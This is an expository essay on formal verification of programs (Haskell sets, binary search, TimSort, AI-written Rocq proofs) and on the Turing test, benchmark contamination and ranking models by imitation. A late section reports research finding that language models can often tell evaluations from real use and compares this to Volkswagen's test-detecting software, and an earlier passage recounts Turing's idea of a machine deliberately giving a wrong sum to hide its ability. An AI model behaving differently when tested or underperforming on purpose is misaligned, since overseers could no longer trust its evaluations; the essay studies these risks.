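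Breitner and colleagues used a program to translate the Haskell code into Coq. They took most of their specifications from existing sources, including the library's comments, its tests and Coq's standard description of sets. Many of the tests stated general properties, for example that the union of A with the union of B and C is the same set as the union of A and B, combined with C. The testing tool QuickCheck tried each property on randomly generated sets. Breitner and colleagues turned such properties into theorems about all sets.

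They verified 1,202 lines of Haskell, using 8.5 lines of proof for each line of code. This covered 66% of the library's functions for general sets and 49% of those for sets of integers. They had hoped to report bugs, but wrote that "there simply were none". For an extended version published in 2021, Breitner and colleagues also verified much of the library's code for maps, which link each item to a value. An undergraduate with limited experience of Haskell and Coq completed most of those proofs.

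Breitner and colleagues credit the library's quality largely to its tests. In 2010 a programmer added a test suite that ran 91% of the code, then reported that it had found no bugs. The change log mentions only one serious bug, in a function whose tests had accidentally been left out of the suite.

But the library once had its own balancing error. It originally allowed one subtree to be four times as large as the other in sets and five times in maps. In 2010 a user, Campbell, found a sequence of insertions and deletions that unbalanced a tree under these limits, and the maintainers lowered both to three. The Coq proof therefore covered a design that the maintainers had already corrected, and confirmed that the new limit works.

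The project also exposed a weakness in the tests for sets of integers. The function that tested whether a tree was properly built checked some conditions only part of the way down the tree, so a badly built tree could have passed. The maintainers corrected the function after Breitner and colleagues reported the problem. While writing the proofs, the team also found an unnecessarily complicated check in the function that joins two sets, and simplifying it made the function 4% faster.

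Breitner and colleagues proved that the trees stay balanced, which limits how many nodes a search visits. They could not prove anything about the running time of the Haskell code, because their translation into Coq captures what each function returns but not how Haskell computes it. They also used unlimited integers to count the items in a general set, where the library uses fixed-size ones. They considered this safe because a set large enough to overflow the library's counter would take up at least 368 exabytes of memory.

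A larger assumption was that the translated code behaves like the original. They couldn't prove this because Haskell had no complete mathematical definition, so they tested it. They had Coq turn the translated sets back into Haskell, and the result passed the library's original test suite.

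## Binary search and TimSort, where tests and proofs missed errors

Breitner and colleagues could safely ignore overflow because no computer has enough memory for a set large enough to cause it. The computer scientist Jon Bentley relied on a similar assumption about arrays when he proved a binary search correct in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, but within twenty years computers could hold arrays large enough to cause overflow.

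### The overflow in binary search

Bentley used binary search to teach programmers to reason with invariants. He proved his version correct and then tested it. Joshua Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that it still contained an error. As a doctoral student, Bloch had learned about invariants from Bentley in person, and he then wrote a version for Java's standard library with the same error. It went unnoticed for about nine years, until it broke someone's program.

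The program keeps two positions, low and high, and the wanted item must lie between them. To find the middle, it adds the two and halves the sum. Java stores these numbers in 32 bits, so the largest possible value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the sum is larger than that, Java's answer for the sum is too small by 2³², or 4,294,967,296.

Suppose a list has 1.5 billion items, at positions 0 to 1,499,999,999, and the wanted item is near the end.

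| Step | Low | High | Low + high | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 0 | 1,499,999,999 | 1,499,999,999 | 749,999,999 |
| Second, in exact arithmetic | 750,000,000 | 1,499,999,999 | 2,249,999,999 | 1,124,999,999 |
| Second, in 32 bits | 750,000,000 | 1,499,999,999 | −2,044,967,297 | −1,022,483,648 |

No list has an item at a negative position, so Java stops the program with an error. A program in C may read unrelated memory instead. On this list, every search for an item in the upper half fails at the second comparison. The error can occur on any list of more than 2³⁰ items, about 1.07 billion.

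Bentley's proof assumed that half the sum of the two positions is their average, which is true of mathematical integers but not always of 32-bit ones. If he had followed Dijkstra's advice to write down every property of the machine that a proof uses, he would probably have noticed the error. Testing could not have helped him much, because Bloch says lists long enough to trigger the error were inconceivable in the 1980s.

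One repair is to calculate low + (high − low)/2, which never exceeds high. In the example it gives 750,000,000 + 374,999,999, the correct middle. Bloch also offered a repair for C, but it was wrong, and he replaced it in 2008 after Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that the C standard doesn't define what happens when such a sum overflows.

Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program even after proving it correct. In 1977, Donald Knuth had ended a note on a data structure by warning readers to beware of bugs in the code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Testing a program catches slips that a proof on paper can miss, such as a mistyped symbol. But Bentley had tested his program, and the tests missed the overflow for as long as the proof did. A proof about 32-bit integers would have failed at the faulty line.

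### TimSort's rule for merging

Tim Peters designed the sorting algorithm TimSort in 2002 for the programming language Python. Java and Android later adopted it. De Gouw and de Boer, two computer scientists who tried to verify it, put the number of computers and phones that use it well into the billions.

TimSort takes advantage of stretches of a list that are already in order, called runs. It finds them from left to right, reverses any that descend, and lengthens short ones (to at least 16 items in Java). It then merges runs in pairs until one is left. Merging two runs takes about as many comparisons as they have items in total, so repeatedly merging a long run with short ones is wasteful. TimSort therefore keeps unmerged runs on a stack, adds each new run to the top, and merges only when the lengths are out of balance.

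Peters's rule required each run to be longer than the one above it, and also longer than the two above it combined. Run lengths therefore grow towards the bottom of the stack at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers. Five waiting runs, for example, need at least 1 + 16 + 17 + 34 + 52 = 120 items, because only the newest run can be shorter than 16. By the same calculation, 39 places on the stack are enough for the longest list Java allows, and Java reserved 40.

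After each new run, TimSort checked the rule only for the top three runs. Suppose runs of 120, 80, 25 and 20 are waiting, with the 20 on top, and a run of 30 arrives.

| Waiting runs, bottom to top | What TimSort does |
|---|---|
| 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 | 25 is less than 20 + 30, so it merges the 20 with its shorter neighbour, the 25 |
| 120, 80, 45, 30 | 80 is more than 45 + 30, and 45 is more than 30, so it stops |

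The run of 120 should be longer than 80 + 45 = 125, but TimSort does not check that far down. The list still comes out sorted, because the runs can be merged in any order. As with OCaml's unbalanced sets, a test that checked only the answers would pass. But the waiting runs can now be shorter than the rule allows, so there can be more of them than Java reserved places for, and then the program crashes.

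### Three repairs in Java

A user discovered the crash before anyone tried to verify TimSort. The user reported it to OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, in *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, which identified the broken rule and included a program that triggered the crash. The user suggested fixing this by also checking the fourth run from the top. The user wrote that a larger stack would work too, but that it was "not easy to prove how much space would suffice". The developers chose the larger stack. Riggs (2013), in *Please review fix for 8011944*, told colleagues that the increase "addresses the issue".

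De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues had verified two simpler sorting programs with KeY, a verification tool for Java, and wanted to try a harder one. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2017), they report that KeY could not prove that the fourth run from the top was longer than the two above it combined. They then worked out how to construct lists that break this rule often enough to overfill the stack.

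| Length of list | Places these lists need | Places Java reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 21 | 19 at first, 24 from 2013 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 |

The 2013 repair enlarged the stack only for lists of medium length. The test program in OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays* (2015) still crashed Java with a longer list made entirely of zeros and ones. Such a list is very unlikely to occur by accident, but an attacker could send one to bring down a service.

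De Gouw and colleagues proposed two repairs, either enlarging the stack to 49 places or adding a check on the fourth run. With the extra check, the runs in the example above would keep merging until a single run of 275 was left. The team preferred the check because it restored the rule, and they verified it with KeY. Python, Android and two other projects all restored the rule. Only the Java developers chose the larger stack, which had no machine-checked proof.

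On a mailing list, one of the Java developers asked where the number 49 came from and how anyone knew it was big enough. Priima (2015), in *8072909*, replied that the paper mentioned it and that a test on a list of about 2.1 billion items had passed.

The paper had derived 49 by hand, and nobody had checked the argument by machine. It depended on a lemma that two neighbouring runs can never both break the rule. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) found a counterexample while analysing the algorithm's running time in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*. In the counterexample, runs arrive with lengths 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27.

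| Event | Waiting runs, bottom to top |
|---|---|
| The first six runs arrive | 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7 |
| The 26 arrives, and three merges follow | 109, 83, 56, 26 |
| The 2 arrives | 109, 83, 56, 26, 2 |
| The 27 arrives, and one merge follows | 109, 83, 56, 28, 27 |

At the end, 109 is less than 83 + 56 and 83 is less than 56 + 28, so two neighbouring runs break the rule. The lemma's proof had assumed, without justification, that when two runs merge at a certain point, the lower one is longer, but here a run of length 25 merges with a run of length 31 above it.

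Auger and colleagues then built a list that needs 50 places, and Java crashed again. They reported it in OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort* (2018). This time the developers changed the merging rule. The code in Doug Lea's *RFR* (2018) checks the fourth run, as the user had suggested five years earlier.

De Gouw and colleagues' verified repair has held up, but they proved only that TimSort always finishes without an error. They had also planned to prove that the resulting list is sorted and contains the original items, but gave up that goal after finding the broken rule. KeY lets users treat integers as unlimited in a proof, an option De Gouw and colleagues rejected as unsuitable for real code. A proof that used it would have missed Bentley's error. Rounding causes a similar problem in proofs about neural networks.

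### The proof of TimSort's running time

Peters announced a running time of O(n log n) without a proof. Auger and colleagues were apparently the first to prove it, more than ten years after several major languages had adopted the algorithm.

A sorting algorithm can keep its stack short and still be slow. For example, it could merge each new run straight into everything before it and never have more than two runs waiting. On a list of n items in runs of two, it would take time proportional to n², because every merge would handle the early items again.

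The proof for TimSort, with the fourth-run check, tracks tokens assigned to the items being sorted. Merging two runs uses one token for each item in them. Every item gets three tokens when its run joins the stack, and three more when a merge moves it one place nearer the bottom. If the newest run is at least as long as the one below it and TimSort merges the two, the items in the newest run can supply all the tokens needed by giving up two each. Those items are now one place lower, so each receives three more. Auger and colleagues go through the other cases and show that no item ever runs out of tokens. The merges that a long new run sets off further down the stack need a separate argument, which limits their total work to a fixed multiple of n.

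The rule about lengths is needed to limit how many tokens an item can receive. Under the rule, run lengths at least double every two places down the stack, so a run has at most about 2 log₂ n others below it. An item therefore receives at most about 6 log₂ n tokens, and the total work for n items is O(n log n).

A closer analysis lowers the worst case to about 1.5 n log₂ n. The sort takes less time when the list has few runs, and a list that is already sorted takes time proportional to n. Auger and colleagues proved the same order of growth for Java's version without the fourth-run check, but their proof was much longer. They could show only that 86 places are always enough for that version, compared with 39 when the rule holds.

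### Whether people should trust proofs about programs

A published proof had misled Java's developers for three years when other mathematicians tried to build on the work and found the mistake. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had argued that mathematics becomes reliable in this way and that program proofs never would. They pointed out that published proofs are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, generalise it and use the result elsewhere.

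De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would do any of this for a program proof, because such proofs are long, dull and tied to one piece of software. People would have to believe them blindly or not at all. They also didn't think that formal logic could replace human readers. They cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, even if it assumed set theory and elementary analysis.

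The journal printed replies that November under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Many readers were delighted. Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, wrote that he could not recall a case where a correctness proof would have been useful. In his experience, the expensive mistakes were in specifications. He cited a survey of 69 organisations in which only 17% of maintenance time went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while 60% went on enhancements, documentation and making programs more efficient.

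Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on verification, disagreed. He wrote that a theorem either follows from its axioms or it doesn't, and that a general election can't decide which. He compared programmers who could only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by trying it on diagrams.

Two other letters raised objections that still matter. In one, Harvey Abramson asked who would verify the verifier. Proof assistants address this by having a small checker examine every step of a proof, so the software that searches for the proof can be large and unreliable. Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point about language models in *Prediction*. If a model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

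Joshua Turner objected that a specification detailed enough for a computer is itself a kind of program, about as long as the original and just as likely to contain mistakes. TimSort partly supports his objection, since de Gouw and colleagues wrote more than 500 lines of specification just to show that it doesn't crash. But most of those lines describe intermediate steps, and a mistake in one of them usually makes the proof fail. A reader who trusts KeY needs to check only the few lines that state the final result.

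The claim that full formal proofs are impractical has not held up. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Georges Gonthier finished a proof of the four-colour theorem in Rocq in 2005, in about 60,000 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a complete Lean proof of the theorem, whose original proof fills 129 pages. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the 13 million lines in 11 days, largely on its own. Nobody will discuss those lines informally, as De Millo and colleagues would have wished, but people no longer need to read them to know that the theorem follows.

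Their broader point has lasted better. People still have to judge whether a specification describes what they want, and no checker can do that for them. Programmers can also reuse and revise proofs in a shared library, which is some of the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible. Rocq's library, for example, includes descendants of Filliâtre and Letouzey's proofs about sets. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when an editor wanted the 1979 paper for a collection of classics, the editor's colleague complained of its "polemical overreach".

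The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, as they can about numbers, because it is an abstract object, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process. Only observation can show whether the machine behaves as the proof assumes, so no proof can guarantee what the machine will do.

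Fetzer's conclusion is correct, and defenders of verification replied that they had never promised certainty about hardware. Engineers also use mathematical models of bridges without proving that the steel is sound. The practical question is how much a model leaves out, and Bentley's left out the limit on the size of integers. A proof about compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries out, doesn't depend on the compiler having translated the program correctly. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, removes much of that dependence for programs proved correct in C. Both approaches still depend on the processor following its documentation, which engineers have to test.

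### The cost of proofs and what AI has changed

Even people who accepted the case for verification could rarely spare the labor it required. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the central program that controls what all other programs may do). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years, or a little over 400 lines per person per year. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of code, compared with about 8 for OCaml's sets. Fixing the program afterwards may also mean fixing the proof.

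AI has greatly reduced the human labour. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means feeding a library random or altered inputs and watching for crashes.

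The fuzz tests, which had checked only a sample of inputs, also supplied the specifications. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted each existing test into a formal statement, which Claude then had to prove for every input up to a size limit. While attempting the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A buffer overflow lets a program write outside its allotted memory.

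EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones have other kinds of processor, which run different compiled code. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, without parallel threads.

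Anthropic and Theorem decided to prove the absence of crashes, but the people who wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen which functions to call and which assertions to check. The proofs don't cover functions that no test calls. They also provide little evidence that the libraries give the right answers. An image decoder that turned every picture black could satisfy such a specification. Claude did go further with one program, the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib, and proved that it conforms to the published standard for the format.

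The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, 900 times as many as for seL4, so confidence in them depends on Rocq's checker, the model of the machine and the converted tests. The size limit also matters, because Bentley's error appears only on lists of more than a billion items, and the list that crashed TimSort in 2015 has 67,108,864 items, which take up 64 megabytes even at one byte each.

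## The Turing test as an empirical measure of intelligence

Anthropic and Theorem could define a crash exactly before they tried to prove that a library never crashes, but nobody can define thinking that exactly. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a way to manage without a definition.

Alan Turing, a British mathematician, first asked whether machines can think. He refused to define "machine" and "think" by common usage, because the answer would then depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he considered the original question "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. He replaced it with the question of how well a machine can play a certain game.

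### The imitation game

In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot describes the game as Turing first set it out, without a machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with them and tries to find out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the usual modern version, a machine and a person each try to convince a judge that they are the human.

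The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004) compares the Turing test to measuring length. A person can check whether a rod is a metre long by holding it against something already accepted as a metre long. Similarly, the Turing test compares a machine with a person, whom everyone already accepts as intelligent, so it needs no account of what intelligence consists of.

The Turing test needs a finished machine, judges and human competitors, and the result covers only the conversations that took place. One conversation proves little, since a judge who guesses between two players is right half the time. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing imagined a jury that judges many times and sometimes questions a real man, because otherwise it could answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking.

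Turing also predicted that by about 2000, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This figure is part of the forecast and not the test, as *Who are you?* (2026) notes, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark. Turing's own standard was how often the interrogator misidentifies the players when they are a man and a woman, and he gave no number for this. Researchers now usually say that a machine passes if judges do no better than chance.

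### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2026) report the first experiment in which a modern AI system passed the three-player version of the test. They had released their first results in 2025. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each took part in eight rounds, with the roles of judge and human witness assigned at random.

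In each round, the judge had five minutes to chat by text with a human and an AI at once, on a split screen. The judge then chose which one seemed human, rated their confidence and explained the choice. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two sets of instructions that Jones and Bergen wrote for the AI systems. In one, they told the system only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In the other, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

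For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple fixed rules. They later ran a second experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute rounds. The table gives the share of rounds in which judges chose the AI as the human.

| System | Instructions | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 | Persona | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
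| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 21% | |

Judges who guessed at random would pick the model as the human 50% of the time. LLaMa's 56% in the five-minute rounds is close enough to that for chance to explain the difference, but GPT-4.5's 73% is not. The judges did detect some difference between GPT-4.5 and people, since reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time, but they usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human.

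The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, although the underlying model was the same. The score therefore reflects both the model and its instructions, and Jones and Bergen did part of the task themselves by deciding what sort of person would be convincing. Bergen told Dolan that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

Whether a system passes also depends on the pass mark. Without the persona, judges identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 64% of rounds, which is within Turing's forecast of no more than 70% but still better than chance. They identified ELIZA correctly in 77% of rounds, so it fails by both standards. Even so, judges chose ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, over a real person in almost a quarter of its rounds, so a single verdict is weak evidence.

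Most judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to choose as the human a witness who made small typing errors, didn't know about some topic or answered directly in an informal way. Students did slightly better than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask each other about life on campus. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people.

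Turing expected machines to hide some of their ability. In one of his examples, an interrogator asks a witness to add 34,957 and 70,764. The witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

### Later tests

*Who are you?* describes an older and much larger game with two players instead of three. More than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or an AI system and then guessed which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when the partner was an AI. In another two-player study, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games with Jones and Bergen's best instructions, while real people passed as human in 66%.

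*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test held in Finnish. The organisers predicted that Finnish language and culture would give the AI away. In 36 games, the judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, and the model met the criterion for passing.

But 36 games are very few, and a small sample favors the machine because it passes when nobody finds a difference. Judges who can identify the machine 55% of the time, slightly better than chance, would often produce a result like this one.

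People are still better than AI models at recognising machines by voice. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time. Nine AI models, which would be much cheaper judges than people, averaged 45%, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models labelled nearly every dialogue as a conversation between two humans.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports a group version of the Turing test in which 17 people and 19 language models talked together, each judging the others and being judged. Participants sometimes took the models for people. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the year, covered 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 37 AI systems. Its tasks included conversation, captioning images, estimating colours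 and predicting where a person will look.

### Block's table of stored replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine that always passed the test might still have no intelligence. He imagined programmers who decide how a certain Aunt Bertha would reply at every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour, and store all the replies in a table. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

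Block assumed that judges could not tell this machine from Aunt Bertha, but he thought it no more intelligent than a teletype that carries a person's messages. He attributed the intelligence in its replies to the people who wrote the table. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar objection in 1956.

Block's machine would not need luck, because it would pass every hour-long test, including tests nobody ever gives it. A monkey at a typewriter might produce sensible answers once, but it would soon fail further tests. Block concluded that intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its replies, which a test of the replies cannot show.

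### Shieber's reply

Shieber agrees that the machine is logically possible, so nobody can deduce intelligence from a passed test. But he argues that a slightly weaker kind of proof is still possible. Computer scientists use *interactive proofs*, in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions, with a small, known chance of error.

His example concerns two large networks of points and lines. Peter claims that they differ in structure, not just in the order of their points. Victoria secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its points and asks Peter which one it came from. If the networks differ in structure, Peter can identify the right one. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy matches both equally well, and he can only guess. So if his claim is false, he passes one round with probability 1/2 and k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in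 a million for 20 rounds.

Shieber thinks that the Turing test can be analysed much like an interactive proof, though he doesn't claim that it formally is one. Suppose we count a machine as having a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions. A judge tries k sequences picked at random, and the machine replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them. If the machine lacked the capacity, the probability of a result this good would be less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

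For 300 sequences, Shieber gives odds of about 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives 1 in 140 million. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the formula is a loose upper limit and the true probability is smaller than either figure.

This rules out the monkey but not Block's machine, which does have the general capacity. Shieber rules out the machine because its table would be too large. A table for a fixed list of questions grows only in proportion to the list, but one that can handle half of all possible conversations doubles in size with every extra bit of information in what the judge may say. He then asks how long a conversation must be before the table no longer fits in the universe.

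| Quantity | Shieber's estimate |
|---|---|
| Smallest length at which space could store anything | 10⁻³⁵ metres |
| Bits per cubic metre, at one bit per smallest volume | 10¹⁰⁵ |
| Volume of the universe that could affect us | Less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres |
| Bits in the universe | 10¹⁸⁴, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ |
| Length of conversation that needs a larger table | log₂ 10²⁰⁰, about 670 bits |
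| The same length in English, at about one bit per character | 670 characters, or 140 words |

People speak about 200 words a minute, so a conversation of less than a minute is enough. The result depends little on the physics. A stricter limit from the theory of black holes reduces the universe's capacity to about 10¹²⁰ bits and the required conversation to 400 characters. If the first estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the conversation would still need only about 4,000 characters, or 800 words.

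For a real machine, the required length is much shorter. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, which has a base-2 logarithm of about 43. By Shieber's reasoning, a full table of replies to messages of more than about 43 characters would not fit in the model, so LLaMa isn't looking up its replies in such a table when it passes for a person.

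Shieber acknowledges most of his argument's premises. The argument relies on physical limits as well as logic. It also assumes that anything with a general capacity for conversation and no enormous lookup table is intelligent. Shieber doesn't defend this assumption. He claims only to have answered Block, and says that another argument against the test might succeed. John Searle, for example, denies that any program, however compact, could be intelligent merely by manipulating symbols.

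The premise about sampling is harder to satisfy. The error rates hold for questions drawn at random from everything a judge could ask, but most of Jones and Bergen's judges chatted about their day. A system that was good only at small talk would have done well with them. Their experiment therefore supports a conclusion about casual conversation, but showing a general capacity would take far more varied questions.

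Someone also has to check that the machine's answers are its own. Block described a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. A machine could use the same trick by forwarding the judge's questions to a hidden person. Shieber notes that cryptographers know of the equivalent attack on interactive proofs.

### Benchmarks and leaked questions

A benchmark has much the same form as the Turing test. Researchers give a finished system a sample of tasks, often compare its score with people's, and draw conclusions about other tasks. The main difference is that they fix the questions in advance, which makes scoring easy and lets them give every system the same test. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns the Turing test into a benchmark by asking AI systems to pick the human in each of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment.

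Shieber argues that an interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the questions, because nobody else knows whether they were unpredictable. A developer can stage an impressive conversation by asking only questions the program handles well, and people who read the transcript afterwards cannot tell that it was staged.

Fixed questions also make Block's table practical. A table for every possible conversation would not fit in the universe, but the answers to 500 published questions fit in a small file. Developers may even supply the answers by accident when they train a language model on vast amounts of internet text, which may include benchmark questions and their solutions.

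SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. For *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models only the written description of a problem and asked which file contained the bug. Without seeing the code or a list of files, the best model was right 76% of the time. On problems from projects outside the benchmark, the best result was 53%. Memorization probably explains much of the gap, though file names may also be easier to guess in some projects than in others.

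Hawkins lists other ways for test data to influence a system. Developers produce training data that imitates a particular benchmark, make mistakes separating training data from test data, or test so many versions that they end up fitting the test. He thinks researchers have relied too much on artificial puzzles chosen by intuition about what intelligence is. He would rather see whether a system can do real work reliably, under the kind of checks banks and insurers apply to their statistical models.

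Besides testing on work newer than the training data, as in the Bitcoin example, he proposes leaving out a whole group of documents. A developer could remove every text on one school subject in one language from the training data and ask for a textbook on that subject in that language. To succeed, the system would have to apply what it had learned in other languages. In a harder version, nobody mentions the subject, and the system has to notice that the textbook is missing.

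Another of his tests is a simulated office job. The system processes documents according to a manual whose rules occasionally conflict. When they do, it should ask for more information or refer the matter to a manager. The easy version includes instructions for handling a possible conflict between rules 7 and 42. The hard version includes only the instruction to process the inbox according to the manual. A system that confidently decides every case fails, even if most of its decisions are right.

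Hawkins describes these tests but reports no results from them. Removing documents from the training data requires training a new model, which is very expensive for large systems and which outsiders cannot do. The office job is easier to try, and success would be useful whatever it shows about intelligence.

### Models that recognise tests

Passing a test supports a prediction about a system's later behaviour only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Software can make a system behave differently during a test, as it did in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran their full emission controls when the engine software detected the conditions of an official test and reduced them on the road.

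Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to estimate how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to be a test. The samples came from 61 sources, some of them tests and some real use. For a random pair of one test and one real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher estimate about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

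The experiment measured whether models could recognise tests when asked, and didn't show that recognising a test changes how they behave. But it weakens the assumption behind every benchmark score that the test cases are a fair sample of later use. Disguising tests better would help only until models learned to recognise the disguised tests too.

### Ranking agents by imitation

The Turing test can also be run without people. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, suggests letting any AI agent serve as the judge and as the one to imitate. Daniel Mitropolsky, a researcher at MIT, says the idea came to him in a conversation with the computer scientist Santosh Vempala. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, then worked out the theory and tried it on nine language models.

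The test compares agents A and B by using a copy of B as the judge. Half the time the judge talks to another copy of B, and half the time to A, which is told to imitate B. If the judge correctly identifies which agent it is talking to with probability at most 1/2 + ε, for some small ε, then A ranks at least as high as B, written A ≥ B. If A ≥ B but B cannot pass as A, then A ranks strictly higher. The reasoning is that if A can pass as B, it can do whatever B can do, at least as far as B can check.

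This produces a consistent ranking only if A ≥ B and B ≥ C together imply A ≥ C. That isn't true of every game. In chess, for example, A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C can beat A. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the implication holds for agents that meet certain conditions. The main condition is that B, when judging, sometimes tells the other player to imitate C and then asks the questions that C would ask.

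Suppose B does this in a share ζ of its games, and judges correctly in at most 1/2 + α of all games. Within that share, its advantage over guessing can be at most α/ζ, or its overall advantage would be more than α. So A must imitate C almost as well as B does, and B can already fool C, with an allowance of β. It follows that A ≥ C with an allowance of

ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ.

Here γ covers any difference between the questions B asks in C's place and those C would ask. The last term, δ, is the chance that A imitates C less well when told to do so directly than when told in the middle of imitating B. The conditions are demanding. If B uses this trick in a tenth of its games, an allowance of 0.1 for A against C follows if β, γ and δ are each 0.025 and α is 0.0025. That value of α means B could be right about A no more than 50.25% of the time. Mitropolsky and colleagues do not claim that current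 models satisfy the conditions.

The definition also has a loophole. If every copy of B knows a secret password, the judge can ask for it, and A will fail even if it is far more capable. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore define a version in which A can question a copy of B before the game starts.

The experiment consisted of 2,160 games between models available in April 2026. Each model's Turing score is the average of how often it fools the other models and how often it judges correctly. The last column gives the models' order on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ordinary benchmarks.

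| Model | Fools the judge | Judges correctly | Turing score | Order on benchmark index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 7 |
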